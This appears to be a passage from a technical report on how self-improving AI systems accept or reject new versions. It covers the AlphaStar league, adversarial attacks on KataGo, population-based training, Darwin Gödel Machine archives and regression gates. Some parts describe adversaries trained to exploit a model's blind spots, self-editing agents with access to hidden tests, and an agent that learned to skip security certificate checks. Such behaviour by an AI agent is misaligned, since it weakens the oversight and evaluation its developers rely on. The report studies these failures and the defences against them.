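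The number of games needed to fill the payoff table grows quickly as versions accumulate. One hundred versions form 4,950 pairs, and at 400 games a pair the table needs about two million games, roughly 40% of the number AlphaGo Zero played in its three-day training run. Researchers are still looking for ways to reduce this computation. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) and *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) both address the problem.

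### The AlphaStar league

DeepMind built the largest such system for StarCraft II, a real-time computer game in which players run an economy and command armies with only partial knowledge of what the opponent is doing. Each player chooses one of three races with different units. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes how they trained the program, AlphaStar, in a league of current agents and frozen copies of earlier ones.

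Most of the agents were trained to expose flaws in other agents' play rather than to become good all-round players. DeepMind (2019) compares them to friends who help a player practise. All agents started from a network trained to imitate human games.

| Role | Number | Trains against | Adds a frozen copy to the league | Restarts from the imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | Current main agents (35% of games), all past players (50%), old versions it can no longer beat and past main exploiters (15%) | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
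| Main exploiter | 3 | Current main agents, or their past versions while the current ones are too strong | On beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After every copy |
| League exploiter | 6 | All past players | On beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | After a copy, with 25% probability |

Main agents face no acceptance test at all, because their copies join on a fixed schedule. Exploiters have a demanding one, but the time limit lets them in even if they fail it. The league can afford this because a weak copy doesn't replace anything and soon gets almost no games. If agent *A* is learning and *B* is a past player from the set *S*, *A* meets *B* with probability

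*f*(P(*A* beats *B*)) / Σ over *C* in *S* of *f*(P(*A* beats *C*)), where *f*(*x*) = (1 − *x*)^*p*

A larger *p* concentrates the games on the hardest opponents. If an agent beats three past players in 95%, 70% and 30% of games, then with *p* = 2 it plays them about 0.4%, 15% and 84% of the time. With even weights, a third of its games would be against an opponent it almost always beats. Exploiters that are still losing use *f*(*x*) = *x*(1 − *x*) instead, which favours opponents near their own level.

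To measure what each part contributed, the team ran smaller experiments with one map and one race. One set left out exploiters and compared four ways of choosing opponents. The ratings come from matches against a separate group of test agents. The last column gives the lowest win rate against any past version, averaged over training.

| Opponents during training | Elo | Worst win rate against past versions |
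|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 1519 | 46% |
| All past versions, evenly | 1143 | 69% |
| All past versions, weighted towards the hardest | 1273 | 70% |
| Half latest, half weighted past versions | 1540 | 71% |

Plain self-play rates only 21 points below the best method, a gap that a gate based on average strength would probably miss. But at a typical point in training, it was losing to at least one of its earlier versions. Training only against past versions fixes this, but the resulting model rates hundreds of points lower after the same number of steps. Mixing the two methods fixes the problem without that loss in rating.

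Adding main exploiters to the league raised the main agents' rating from 1540 to 1693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1824. A measure of how well the whole league holds up against rival leagues rose from 6% to 35% and then 62%. In the full run, the league grew to almost 900 players and contained about three million rock-paper-scissors trios, in which each player beat the next at least 70% of the time. Only around 200 of those trios consisted entirely of main agents, so almost all of them included at least one exploiter.

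AlphaStar's final agents ranked above 99.8% of active human players. They played under anonymous accounts, so, as Vinyals and colleagues note, the ranking does not measure how they would perform against people who played them repeatedly and looked for weaknesses. Huang, Wu and colleagues at Tencent later gave exploiters specific goals to pursue and found that these exploiters were much better at spotting weaknesses than AlphaStar's.

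### Beating KataGo without being good at Go

Wang and colleagues tested whether self-play had left KataGo, then the strongest public Go program, with weaknesses of this kind. They froze a KataGo network and trained an adversary solely to beat it. The adversary started from random weights, learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's network during its search to predict KataGo's replies. It first played against early KataGo networks, then against stronger ones that used more search as it started winning.

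The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early under the scoring rules for computer Go. After the researchers added a hand-written rule against such passes, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

A second attack, against the repaired program, exposed a deeper problem. KataGo badly misjudges whether certain large, ring-shaped groups of its own stones are safe. The second adversary won 97.3% of games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans. The adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. Training the adversary took 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. KataGo typically put its own chance of winning above 99% until just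 before it lost the group.

Human amateurs beat this adversary, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats them. This is the same kind of cycle as the 60% circle, but far more extreme. The adversary's 97.3% win rate against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 620 Elo points. AlphaGo Zero's gate would have promoted the adversary if someone had entered it as a candidate against KataGo.

People can also learn the strategy. One member of the team, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, beat a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server more than 90% of the time. The expert also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would practically never lose.

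This doesn't fit well with the spinning top model, which predicts that cycles become rarer as players get stronger. Even KataGo may be far from perfect play, where the top narrows. The mismatch may also arise because Czarnecki and colleagues sampled players from ordinary search programs, while Wang and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to find a cycle.

### Repairs that hold until the next attacker

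KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions in which the weakness matters. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network that searched only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks, and it won again with a variation on the same idea.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this repair on later networks and tried two others. In one, a network and an adversary took turns learning to beat each other for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers trained a new Go program built on a transformer, in case the weakness came from the older type of network. Every program lost a large share of games to a newly trained attacker.

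| Program under attack | Positions searched per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023, with training on the weak positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, same training continued | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more positions added | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds against adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs did help. The attackers generally did worse than the original adversary did against the unrepaired KataGo, and the repaired networks were harder to beat when they searched more. FAR.AI, the research organisation that ran the study, reports in *Beyond the Board* that the attacker that won 65% of games against the December 2023 network won 27% when that network searched 65,536 positions.

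The nine-round experiment is the most relevant to an acceptance gate. The final network beat all the earlier adversaries, so it would have passed a test against every known attack. A new attacker, trained without access to the intermediate networks and with less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the network, then beat it in 81% of games at 512 positions per move. At 4,096 positions, the same attacker won only 4%. Beating the known attackers showed that the network had learned to handle them, but was much weaker evidence that it could handle a new one.

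Nearly all the successful attackers exploited the same broad weakness. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer argues that the variant an attacker settles on means little, because ring-shaped groups can take many forms. People find the variants about equally easy to handle, but the networks did not apply what they had learned from one variant to the next. Tseng and colleagues found one other weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones. An attacker using it won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but did worse against deeper search.

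Changing the type of network did not help, so the researchers suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness. A program that only faces opponents that play the way it does tends not to explore positions that all of them misjudge. KataGo's switch to transformers in August 2026 is therefore unlikely to remove the weakness by itself.

Two events in 2026 suggest that a Go program can be stronger than the best human in ordinary play and still lose to people who know its weakness. In July, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, lost the first game of a match against KataGo and won the next two, as 강 (2026) reports in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. Shin had a two-stone handicap, worth a lead of about 17 points, and KataGo had 20 seconds per move, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports that in August, Ke Jie, who lost 0–3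 to AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs with deliberately senseless moves, even when the program has a nine-stone handicap. His remark is much weaker evidence than a controlled test, but it matches what Wang and colleagues' expert did.

### Rating inflation

A system that adds up the gains from its own promotion matches will usually overstate its progress against outside opponents. One cause is that the total includes the cyclic part of every win, which can disappear or reverse against a different opponent. In the 65% example, each promotion adds about 108 Elo points, so C appears to be 215 points stronger than A, but the two are equal when they play each other.

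Selection adds to the rating inflation, because candidates pass the gate partly by luck. If SAI's ten candidates are all only as strong as the incumbent, the best scorer still averages 61% by chance, which converts to a gain of 78 Elo points. Twenty such generations would add more than 1,500 points without any improvement in play.

A candidate can also do better against its predecessor by learning that predecessor's particular mistakes. In an extreme case, an adversary that led KataGo by 620 Elo points won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without further training, which put it about 475 and 575 points behind them. An ordinary successor shares most of its predecessor's general skill and will lose far less of its advantage against other opponents. AlphaStar's plain self-play agent, for instance, rated almost as high as the best alternative against test agents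 from outside its training run.

Playing old versions removes the inflation caused by short cycles, but not the inflation caused by mistakes the whole lineage shares. To remove the latter, the evaluator needs opponents with a different history. Vinyals and colleagues kept 17 test agents outside the league, each trained to follow a chosen strategy such as an early attack from the air. The main agents did better against them as training went on, which suggests that their gains inside the league were not just inflation.

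### The price of looking for weaknesses

AlphaStar's league trained 12 agents on 32 TPU chips each for 44 days, about 17,000 chip-days in total. Nine of the 12 were exploiters, so three-quarters of the training hardware went into finding weaknesses. In Tseng and colleagues' nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the defender to resist known ones.

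A gate could measure exploitability more directly by training a new attacker against every candidate and rejecting any candidate that loses to its attacker more often than the incumbent lost to its own. The main attack on KataGo took about 2,200 GPU-days, which is practical before a major release but not for each of the hundreds of networks in a training run. Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues both suggest that PSRO or a league might produce a more robust Go program, but neither team trained one that way.

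A failed attack is weak evidence of safety, even if it used a lot of compute. In three of the nine rounds, the attacker did poorly against the network it had trained to beat, and a gate would have recorded those networks as much harder to exploit. The final attacker, which trained for longer, beat all three. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck.

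## Keeping many versions: population-based training and archives

The AlphaStar league keeps old versions as opponents. A system can also keep several versions as starting points for further changes, so that a version that scores badly now may still lead to a better one. But the system must still choose which versions to train or edit further, and that choice can favor immediate gains as much as a greedy gate does.

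### Population-based training

Training a neural network requires settings that the training itself does not adjust, such as the learning rate. These settings, called hyperparameters, strongly affect the result, and the best values often change as training goes on. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, look for good values during training by running a population of 10 to 80 networks side by side. Each member repeats this loop:

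1. It trains with its own settings and records a score, for example its average reward over the last ten games.
2. It becomes ready for a comparison once it has trained long enough since the last one. In the game experiments this takes between 1 and 10 million steps of play.
3. A rule compares it with other members. If it loses, it discards its own weights and settings and copies those of a better member.
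4. After copying, it multiplies each setting at random by 0.8 or 1.2, then goes back to training.

Jaderberg and colleagues use two main rules for the third step. Under truncation selection, a member in the bottom 20% of the population copies a random member of the top 20%. Under the t-test rule, each member picks one other member at random and copies it only if the other has a higher average reward and the difference is statistically significant. Welch's t-test measures this by dividing the difference between the averages by its standard error:

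*t* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / √(*s*₁²/10 + *s*₂²/10)

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two averages over ten games, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations.

Suppose ten members, A to J, average 71, 68, 66, 65, 63, 62, 60, 57, 52 and 48 points, and each member's rewards have a standard deviation of 15. Truncation selection replaces I and J. If J draws A, whose learning rate is 0.0010, J copies A's weights and continues with a rate of 0.0008 or 0.0012. Under the t-test rule at the usual 5% level, a member copies the one it draws only if that one leads by at least 14.1 points. J then copies if it draws any of A to E, and I copies only if it draws A or B. The other eight stay unchanged whichever member they draw.

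Truncation selection replaces two of the ten members every round, even if all ten are equally good and their scores differ only by luck. In that case, all ten would descend from a single original network after about 30 rounds on average. The t-test rule would make about one such replacement every four rounds. Under both rules, the discarded networks are lost. Jaderberg and colleagues found that populations of ten or fewer gave more variable and sometimes worse results, which they attribute to a lack of diversity. Populations of 20 to 40 were enough for consistent gains.

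The method beat random search with the same number of networks in all three groups of games. On 15 levels of DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional game worlds, it averaged 106% of human performance, compared with 93% for random search. It scored 181% compared with 147% on four Atari games, and 39% compared with 36% on small StarCraft II tasks. For English-to-German translation, the method used one set of sentences to choose which networks to copy and a separate set to measure the result. Compared with a carefully tuned model, it raised BLEU, a standard score for translation quality, by 0.52 points on the first set and 0.35 on the second, so about a third of the gain did not carry over to the second set.

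### Settings that pay off too soon

A high learning rate makes large changes to the weights, which helps early in training but stops the network from settling. Lowering the rate usually raises accuracy at once but slows learning afterwards. Population-based training compares scores after a short interval, so it tends to favour members that have just lowered their rate, and the rest of the population copies them.

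*Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (Dalibard and Jaderberg, 2021) demonstrates this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A good hand-tuned schedule keeps the learning rate high for about 30 passes through the images, then cuts it to a tenth. Population-based training compared members roughly every two passes and could halve the rate each time, so four halvings could bring it below a tenth of its starting value in about eight passes. A network trained on the schedules the population found averaged 71.7% accuracy, compared with 76.6% for the hand-tuned schedule.

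The failure did not appear in the 2017 translation experiment, where the population found a schedule much like the hand-tuned one. Where it does appear, a stricter test of the current scores would not help, because the member with the lower rate really is better at that moment.

Dalibard and Jaderberg's remedy, called FIRE PBT, judges some members by how fast their weights can still improve. It splits the population into groups. The first group works as before, copying whichever member has the highest accuracy. To judge a member of the second group, a separate worker called an evaluator trains that member's weights with the settings of the first group's best member and records how accuracy rises. The method compares two of these curves only from the point where both have reached the same accuracy, and the member whose accuracy then rises faster counts as fitter. A network that has kept a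 high learning rate may be less accurate now, but in the trial it can overtake one that lowered its rate early. Further groups can be added above the second and work in the same way.

An evaluator's weights replace those of the member in the first group only if the evaluator meets two conditions. Its best accuracy over the shared stretch of the two curves must be higher than the member's, and it must be ahead at enough of the measured points for a binomial test to give a probability below 1%. With 12 shared points, that means at least 11. Successive points on a training curve resemble one another, so the true error rate is probably higher than the nominal 1%.

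With 50 workers, FIRE PBT's schedules reached 76.5%, almost the same as the hand-tuned schedule. With 22 workers, they reached 76.0%. The method also learned faster and reached higher final performance than ordinary population-based training on two simulated walking tasks, in three runs per method. On ImageNet, it uses 18 of the 50 workers as evaluators, so more than a third of the computation goes to evaluation. It also assumes that, of two equally accurate networks training with similar settings, the one improving faster will end up better. This assumption held well enough in these experiments, but it isn't guaranteed to hold.

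### The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive

A population of fixed size still loses a version for every one it copies. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues built as a practical alternative to the Gödel machine's proof requirement, keeps every version that works. It starts with one coding agent, which produces a new agent each time it rewrites its own program. The weights of its language model don't change.

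A new agent enters the archive if its program runs and it can still edit code. It doesn't have to score higher than its parent or any other agent. In the main experiment, 51% of new agents met this condition, and the system discarded the rest because they could no longer modify themselves.

The stricter choice comes later, when the system picks a parent for the next edit. If an agent solves a share α of its test tasks and already has *n* working children, its chance of selection is proportional to

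1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*)

The first factor favours high scores and the second favours agents that the system has rarely tried. For example, an archive might hold three agents. The first solves 50% of tasks and has four working children, the second solves 40% and has none, and the third solves 20% and has none. The system picks them with probabilities of about 24%, 65% and 11%. Any agent short of a perfect score keeps some chance of being picked, so the system can return to an old version at any time.

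Another language model reads the chosen parent's record on a failed task and proposes one general improvement, which the parent then makes to its own program. That record includes the task's hidden tests, so the benchmark is not held-out data. Zhang and colleagues read the logs and edits and found no sign that agents had memorised answers.

### Testing in stages

Testing every new agent thoroughly would cost too much, so the system runs more tests on agents that look promising. It uses SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an agent must fix reported problems in real Python projects. Every new agent first tries 10 tasks, which show whether it can still edit code. If it can, it tries 50 more. An agent that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the two best in the archive gets another 140, for a total of 200.

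The stages save money, but each has its own error rate. For an agent that solves 40% of tasks, the standard error is 6.3 percentage points on 60 tasks and 3.5 points on 200. Ten tasks are too few to measure skill well. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar first stage and discards any agent that solves none of its 10 tasks. An agent with a 20% chance of solving each task would be discarded 11% of the time.

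An early false rejection need not be final. In the *Hyperagents* experiments, Zhang and colleagues give an agent that fails the first stage a score of zero on every remaining task. When they train agents for two kinds of work at once, failing the first stage in one also stops further testing in the other. The agent stays in the archive, but the system is unlikely to build on it because its score is low.

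### How much the archive added

After 80 rounds, the best agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20% for the first agent. Its improvements included editing single passages instead of overwriting whole files, and making several attempts at a task and having a language model choose among them. A separate experiment used Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages.

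Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with three reduced versions. The first always edited the newest working agent and kept no archive. The second kept the archive but used the original agent to write every edit. The third always edited the agent with the highest score.

| System | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
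| Newest working agent only | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Original agent writes all edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edits the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The last row is the most relevant to acceptance gates because always editing the best agent works like a greedy gate, where a new agent takes over only by scoring higher. This greedy rule achieved about two-thirds of the gain on both benchmarks. The rule that accepts any working version achieved hardly any, so a simple gate would also provide most of the archive's advantage over that rule.

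The size of the remaining advantage, roughly 8 to 10 points, is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. They estimate that a full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, compared with $10,000 for each of the first two reduced versions. In a later comparison by Wang and colleagues, the Darwin Gödel Machine led SICA, a coding agent that always edits its best version, by only 3.3 points on SWE-bench and 1.7 on Polyglot. Repeated errors had stopped SICA from making progress on SWE-bench before it used half of its test budget.

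The family tree of the best SWE-bench agent gives a more concrete reason for keeping versions that look worse. Two of its ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, scored below their parents. A greedy gate would have rejected both, so it would never have produced this agent. It might still have found an equally good agent by another route, and with standard errors of several points, either drop in score could be partly noise.

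Tests on another benchmark and with other language models suggest that some of the improvements carry over. The agent developed on SWE-bench also solved 28.9% of Polyglot tasks, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. With a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5% on SWE-bench, while the starting agent scored 19.0%. The agent developed on Polyglot transferred less well. With two other language models, it scored only 1.3 and 1.2 points higher than the starting agent, which is well within the noise.

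### Judging a version by its descendants

FIRE PBT judges a network by how well it performs after further training. Wang and colleagues apply a similar idea to self-editing agents in the Huxley-Gödel Machine. They argue that an agent's own score is a poor guide to which agent the system should edit next, because further edits may not improve a strong agent, while a weaker one may have a program that is easier to improve.

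They call an agent together with all its descendants a clade, a term from biology. The quantity they want to know is clade metaproductivity, the expected performance of the best agent in the clade when the search ends:

CMP(*a*) = E[max over *a*′ in the clade of *a* of U(*a*′)]

U(*a*′) is the share of tasks that agent *a*′ solves. Nobody knows this value during the search, so the system estimates it by pooling every test that any member of the clade has taken:

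estimated CMP(*a*) = tasks solved in the clade / tasks attempted in the clade

Suppose agent A solves 30 of 60 tasks and its two children solve 24 and 21. Agent B solves only 24, but its children solve 30 and 33. The pooled score is 75 out of 180 (42%) for A's clade and 87 out of 180 (48%) for B's. B therefore ranks higher by pooled score, although a greedy rule would choose A.

The correlations given earlier between each score and the performance of an agent's best descendant are weighted, so estimates based on more tests count more. The table adds the unweighted correlations. For the pooled score, Wang and colleagues left out the agent itself and the branch containing the best descendant, because including them would have revealed the result being predicted.

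| Score that guided the search | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score (SICA) | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Own score (Darwin Gödel Machine) | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Pooled score (Huxley-Gödel Machine) | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

An agent's own score is a weak predictor in every column. The pooled score is a better one, but on SWE-bench its lead nearly disappears without the weighting. The search may also raise the correlation, because it makes more edits in clades with a high pooled score, which gives those clades more chances to produce an outstanding agent.

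The pooled score doesn't help evaluate a brand-new agent either. An agent without children has only its own tests, so its pooled score is the same as its own score. Once the agent has descendants, their results can correct the initial estimate.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine also allocates tests differently. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new agent on a fixed block of tasks, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine decides after every task whether to test an existing agent again or create a new one. It creates one whenever the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. After 800 tests this allows about 55 agents, with an average of fewer than 15 tests each. To choose which agent to edit, it draws a random value for each clade from a probability distribution based on that clade's successes and failures, then edits the agent whose clade has the highest value. Clades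 with few tests have wide distributions, so they sometimes draw the highest value even if their results so far are poor.

The three methods started from the same agent, which solved 40% of the 60 SWE-bench tasks. After 800 tests each, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7%, the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3% and SICA 50.0%. The lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine is two tasks out of 60, far too few to show that the search found a better agent. The time saving is much clearer. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours on SWE-bench and 347 on Polyglot, compared with 1,231 and 2,385 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, partly because it could run tests and edits in parallel without waiting for a whole block to finish.

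### What later systems changed

Weng and colleagues keep the Darwin Gödel Machine's lenient admission rule but choose parents in groups, whose members then share what they have learned. To rank agents, they multiply each agent's score by the square root of its novelty, which measures how much the set of tasks it solves differs from the sets solved by the most similar agents. An agent that scores 40% with a novelty of 0.09 gets 0.12 and ranks above one that scores 50% with a novelty of 0.04, which gets 0.10.

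Their best agent solved 71.0% of SWE-bench Verified, while a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that produced the same number of agents reached 56.7%. Both systems switched to a stronger language model for the last third of the run. The comparison is therefore fair in that respect, but better agent programs don't account for all of the rise from 20%. The experiment changed both parent selection and information sharing, so the result does not show how much the novelty score contributed.

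*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the Huxley-Gödel Machine's rule for choosing which agent to test or edit, but changes the evidence behind each edit. That evidence can include an agent's results on several tasks or another lineage's attempt at the same task. With a fixed language model of 35 billion parameters, changes to the agent's program alone raised the score on Polyglot from 50.8% to 93.3%. The system also gives extra weight to tasks that some earlier agent has failed. This makes the tests more useful for finding faults, but it makes the scores that guide the search harder to compare, because an agent tested mostly on those tasks will look weaker than one tested on an ordinary mix.

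*Hyperagents* also lets agents rewrite the procedure that proposes improvements. Some agents wrote performance trackers that compared the average of the last five versions with that of the five before. One agent noted that an edit had raised its share of accepted papers to 94% and lowered its accuracy to 52%, and the next edit was meant to correct this. In the main experiments, however, Zhang and colleagues did not let agents change how they were tested or how parents were selected. They kept both fixed for stability and safety, and to isolate the effect of the agents' own changes. In a preliminary experiment, they did let agents edit parent selection.

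The archive helped with designing robot rewards, as it had with reviewing papers. The median score was 0.372 with the archive and 0.116 without it.

### Choosing the version to deploy

An archive can tolerate a bad addition because the new version doesn't replace any existing one. If an edit breaks the agent's file search, for example, the next edit can still start from the parent. In a single lineage, every later version would have to repair the damage or work around it. The drawback is that the system keeps testing and editing versions that never lead to a better agent, and it ends up with dozens of agents when its users need only one.

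Picking the highest score at that point applies a greedy gate to the whole archive at once, and luck inflates the winner's score, as it does with SAI's ten candidate networks. Suppose an archive holds 40 agents, each with a 40% chance of solving any task. If each agent attempts 60 tasks, the best score would be about 54% on average, although all the agents are equally good. Testing the winner on another 140 tasks would reveal most of this inflation, but if the system averages all 200 results, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, the winner's score would still be about 44%. Its score on the 140 new tasks alone would be about 40%. Luck would affect the scores less if the tasks had more predictable outcomes.

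The Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot result fits this pattern. The best agent solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks used in selecting it, but only 30.7% of the full benchmark. The starting agent scored about 14% on both, so the smaller set was not noticeably easier for it.

Wang and colleagues therefore use a separate rule for the final choice. They estimate each agent's true success rate cautiously, using a low percentile of the range that its results support, and return the agent with the highest estimate. At the 5th percentile, for example, an agent that has solved 60 of 100 tasks gets about 52%, while one that has solved 7 of 10 gets about 44%, so the rule picks the first despite its lower raw success rate. The rule also protects against a bias that the team noticed in its own runs. Easy tasks finish sooner, so many agents had a perfect record after their first ten results and then fell back quickly.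 The bias had almost disappeared after 50 results.

A cautious estimate from the same tasks still can't show whether an agent has adapted to those specific tasks. *Hyperagents* therefore uses three sets of papers for its paper-review agents: one to learn from, one to guide selection, and one to test only the agents finally chosen. Wang and colleagues ran a similar check after a longer search on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search had never used, the starting agent solved 34.8% and the chosen agent 40.1%, a gain about two-thirds as large in percentage points.

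None of these rules would catch a flaw that the tests don't measure. The agent that learned to skip security certificate checks would have entered any of these archives, and if it scored well, the system would have edited it more often and spread the flaw to more descendants. The archive would still contain versions from before the flaw, with a record of every change since, but someone would have to know of a reason to go back to them.

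## Replacing a model that keeps learning: forgetting and regressions

A company that runs a chatbot or a fraud filter usually serves one version to most of its users. It retrains that version as the world changes and new data comes in, so every candidate would replace a version people already rely on. The gate has to check that the candidate is better overall and that it can still do what the incumbent did.

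### From new data to full release

TFX, Google's toolkit for production machine learning, automates the middle of the usual release path. The whole path looks roughly like this:

1. **Data checks.** Before training, software looks for missing fields, impossible values and sudden shifts in the new data. If a price field changes from dollars to cents, training may still finish without an error message.
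2. **Comparison with the incumbent.** A TFX component called the Evaluator runs both models on the same held-out data. If the candidate meets the developers' criteria, the Evaluator "blesses" it, which means it records a yes.
3. **Subgroups.** The Evaluator repeats the comparison on slices of the data, such as trips that began at a particular hour.
4. **Serving check.** An optional component tests whether the model can run in production at all. According to TensorFlow's *The Pusher TFX Pipeline Component*, the component that sends models to production relies on the Evaluator's blessing and, where a team uses it, on this one.
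5. **Silent parallel running.** The candidate receives copies of live requests. The system logs its answers, but users see only the incumbent's.
6. **A small share of users.** A few per cent of users get the candidate's answers, and the team compares their behaviour with everyone else's.
7. **Full release.** The old version stays ready to run, so that the team can roll back.

Silent running reveals crashes, slow responses and kinds of request missing from the test set, but not how people react to the answers. A small trial shows their reactions but can miss rare faults. If a fault appears in one conversation in 10,000, a trial of 20,000 conversations has about a 14% chance of missing it.

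The sample configuration in TensorFlow's *The Evaluator TFX Pipeline Component* requires a candidate's accuracy to be at least 50% and no more than 0.0000000001 below the baseline's, both overall and for each hour of the day. The baseline is the latest blessed model. After a rollback, that may still be the version that failed in production. If so, the team has to change the baseline too, or the next candidate will only need to match the version they withdrew.

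### Forgetting and backward transfer

Forgetting happens because a neural network stores old and new abilities in the same weights. Training on a new task changes those weights to reduce errors on that task, and the calculation doesn't include errors on earlier tasks.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, measure this by training a network on *T* tasks in sequence and testing it on all of them after each one. If *R*ᵢ,ⱼ is the accuracy on task *j* just after the network has learned task *i*, backward transfer is

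BWT = (1/(*T* − 1)) × Σ from *i* = 1 to *T* − 1 of (*R*_T,ᵢ − *R*ᵢ,ᵢ)

The formula averages the change in accuracy on each earlier task, from right after the network learned it to the end of training. A negative result means forgetting, and a positive one means that later training helped. Suppose a network learns three tasks. Its accuracy on task 1 falls from 90% to 70% by the end, and its accuracy on task 2 rises from 80% to 84%. Backward transfer is (−20 + 4)/2 = −8 points. Even with only two tasks in the average, this result obscures the 20-point drop on task 1.

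In one of their experiments, the 20 tasks were to recognise handwritten digits, rotated by a different angle in each task. A network that trained on the tasks in order, making five passes through each, ended with an average accuracy of 43% and a backward transfer of −40 points. The same network reached 89% when it trained on examples from all the tasks shuffled together, so it could learn all 20, and the lower accuracy came from training on them in order.

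Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's remedy stores some examples from every earlier task. Before each training step, it checks whether the step would increase the error on any task's stored examples and, if so, alters the step. This works like a separate veto for each old task, applied during training rather than at release, but it can protect only tasks with stored examples. Average accuracy again reached 89%, with a backward transfer of −2 points.

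### How much language models forget

There is no list of every task a language model has learned, so researchers test it on a selection of benchmarks before and after further training. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), Chen, Razin and colleagues trained models on one task and measured the gain on that task and the average drop on others, which included mathematics and two sets of safety tests. They compared supervised fine-tuning on correct answers written by a larger model with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries the task itself and training reinforces its successful attempts.

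| Model and training task | Fine-tuning: gain | Fine-tuning: drop elsewhere | Reinforcement learning: gain | Reinforcement learning: drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
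| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

All figures are percentage points, and a negative drop is a small improvement. A gate that tested only the target task would accept all 12 of these candidates. For instruction following, it would rank the fine-tuned Llama above the other, which gained 7 points less but also lost 24 points less on other tasks.

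Chen and colleagues traced the difference to where the training answers come from. Reinforcement learning uses answers the current model tends to give, so the model needs to change less. Fine-tuning on answers the model generated once, before training, still caused severe forgetting, but when the model generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data, it forgot little or nothing.

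Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, also found that reinforcement learning forgets less, and proposed a way to predict forgetting without testing any old task. They used KL divergence, a standard measure, to calculate how far the model's output probabilities on the new task had moved from the original model's. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in language models. Chen and colleagues report that the relationship did not always hold in their experiments. An engineer could therefore use KL divergence as a warning that takes little compute during training, but would still need to test the old abilities directly.

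Losses of 30 points are probably not typical of commercial training. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after common kinds of further training, in almost 30 combinations and on 12 benchmarks. They found mostly low to moderate forgetting, with larger losses on questions about culture and factual knowledge. When the aim was to improve reasoning, they found similar forgetting from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The severe losses come from training on one narrow task, which is closer to what a self-improving system does when it repeatedly trains on its latest failures.

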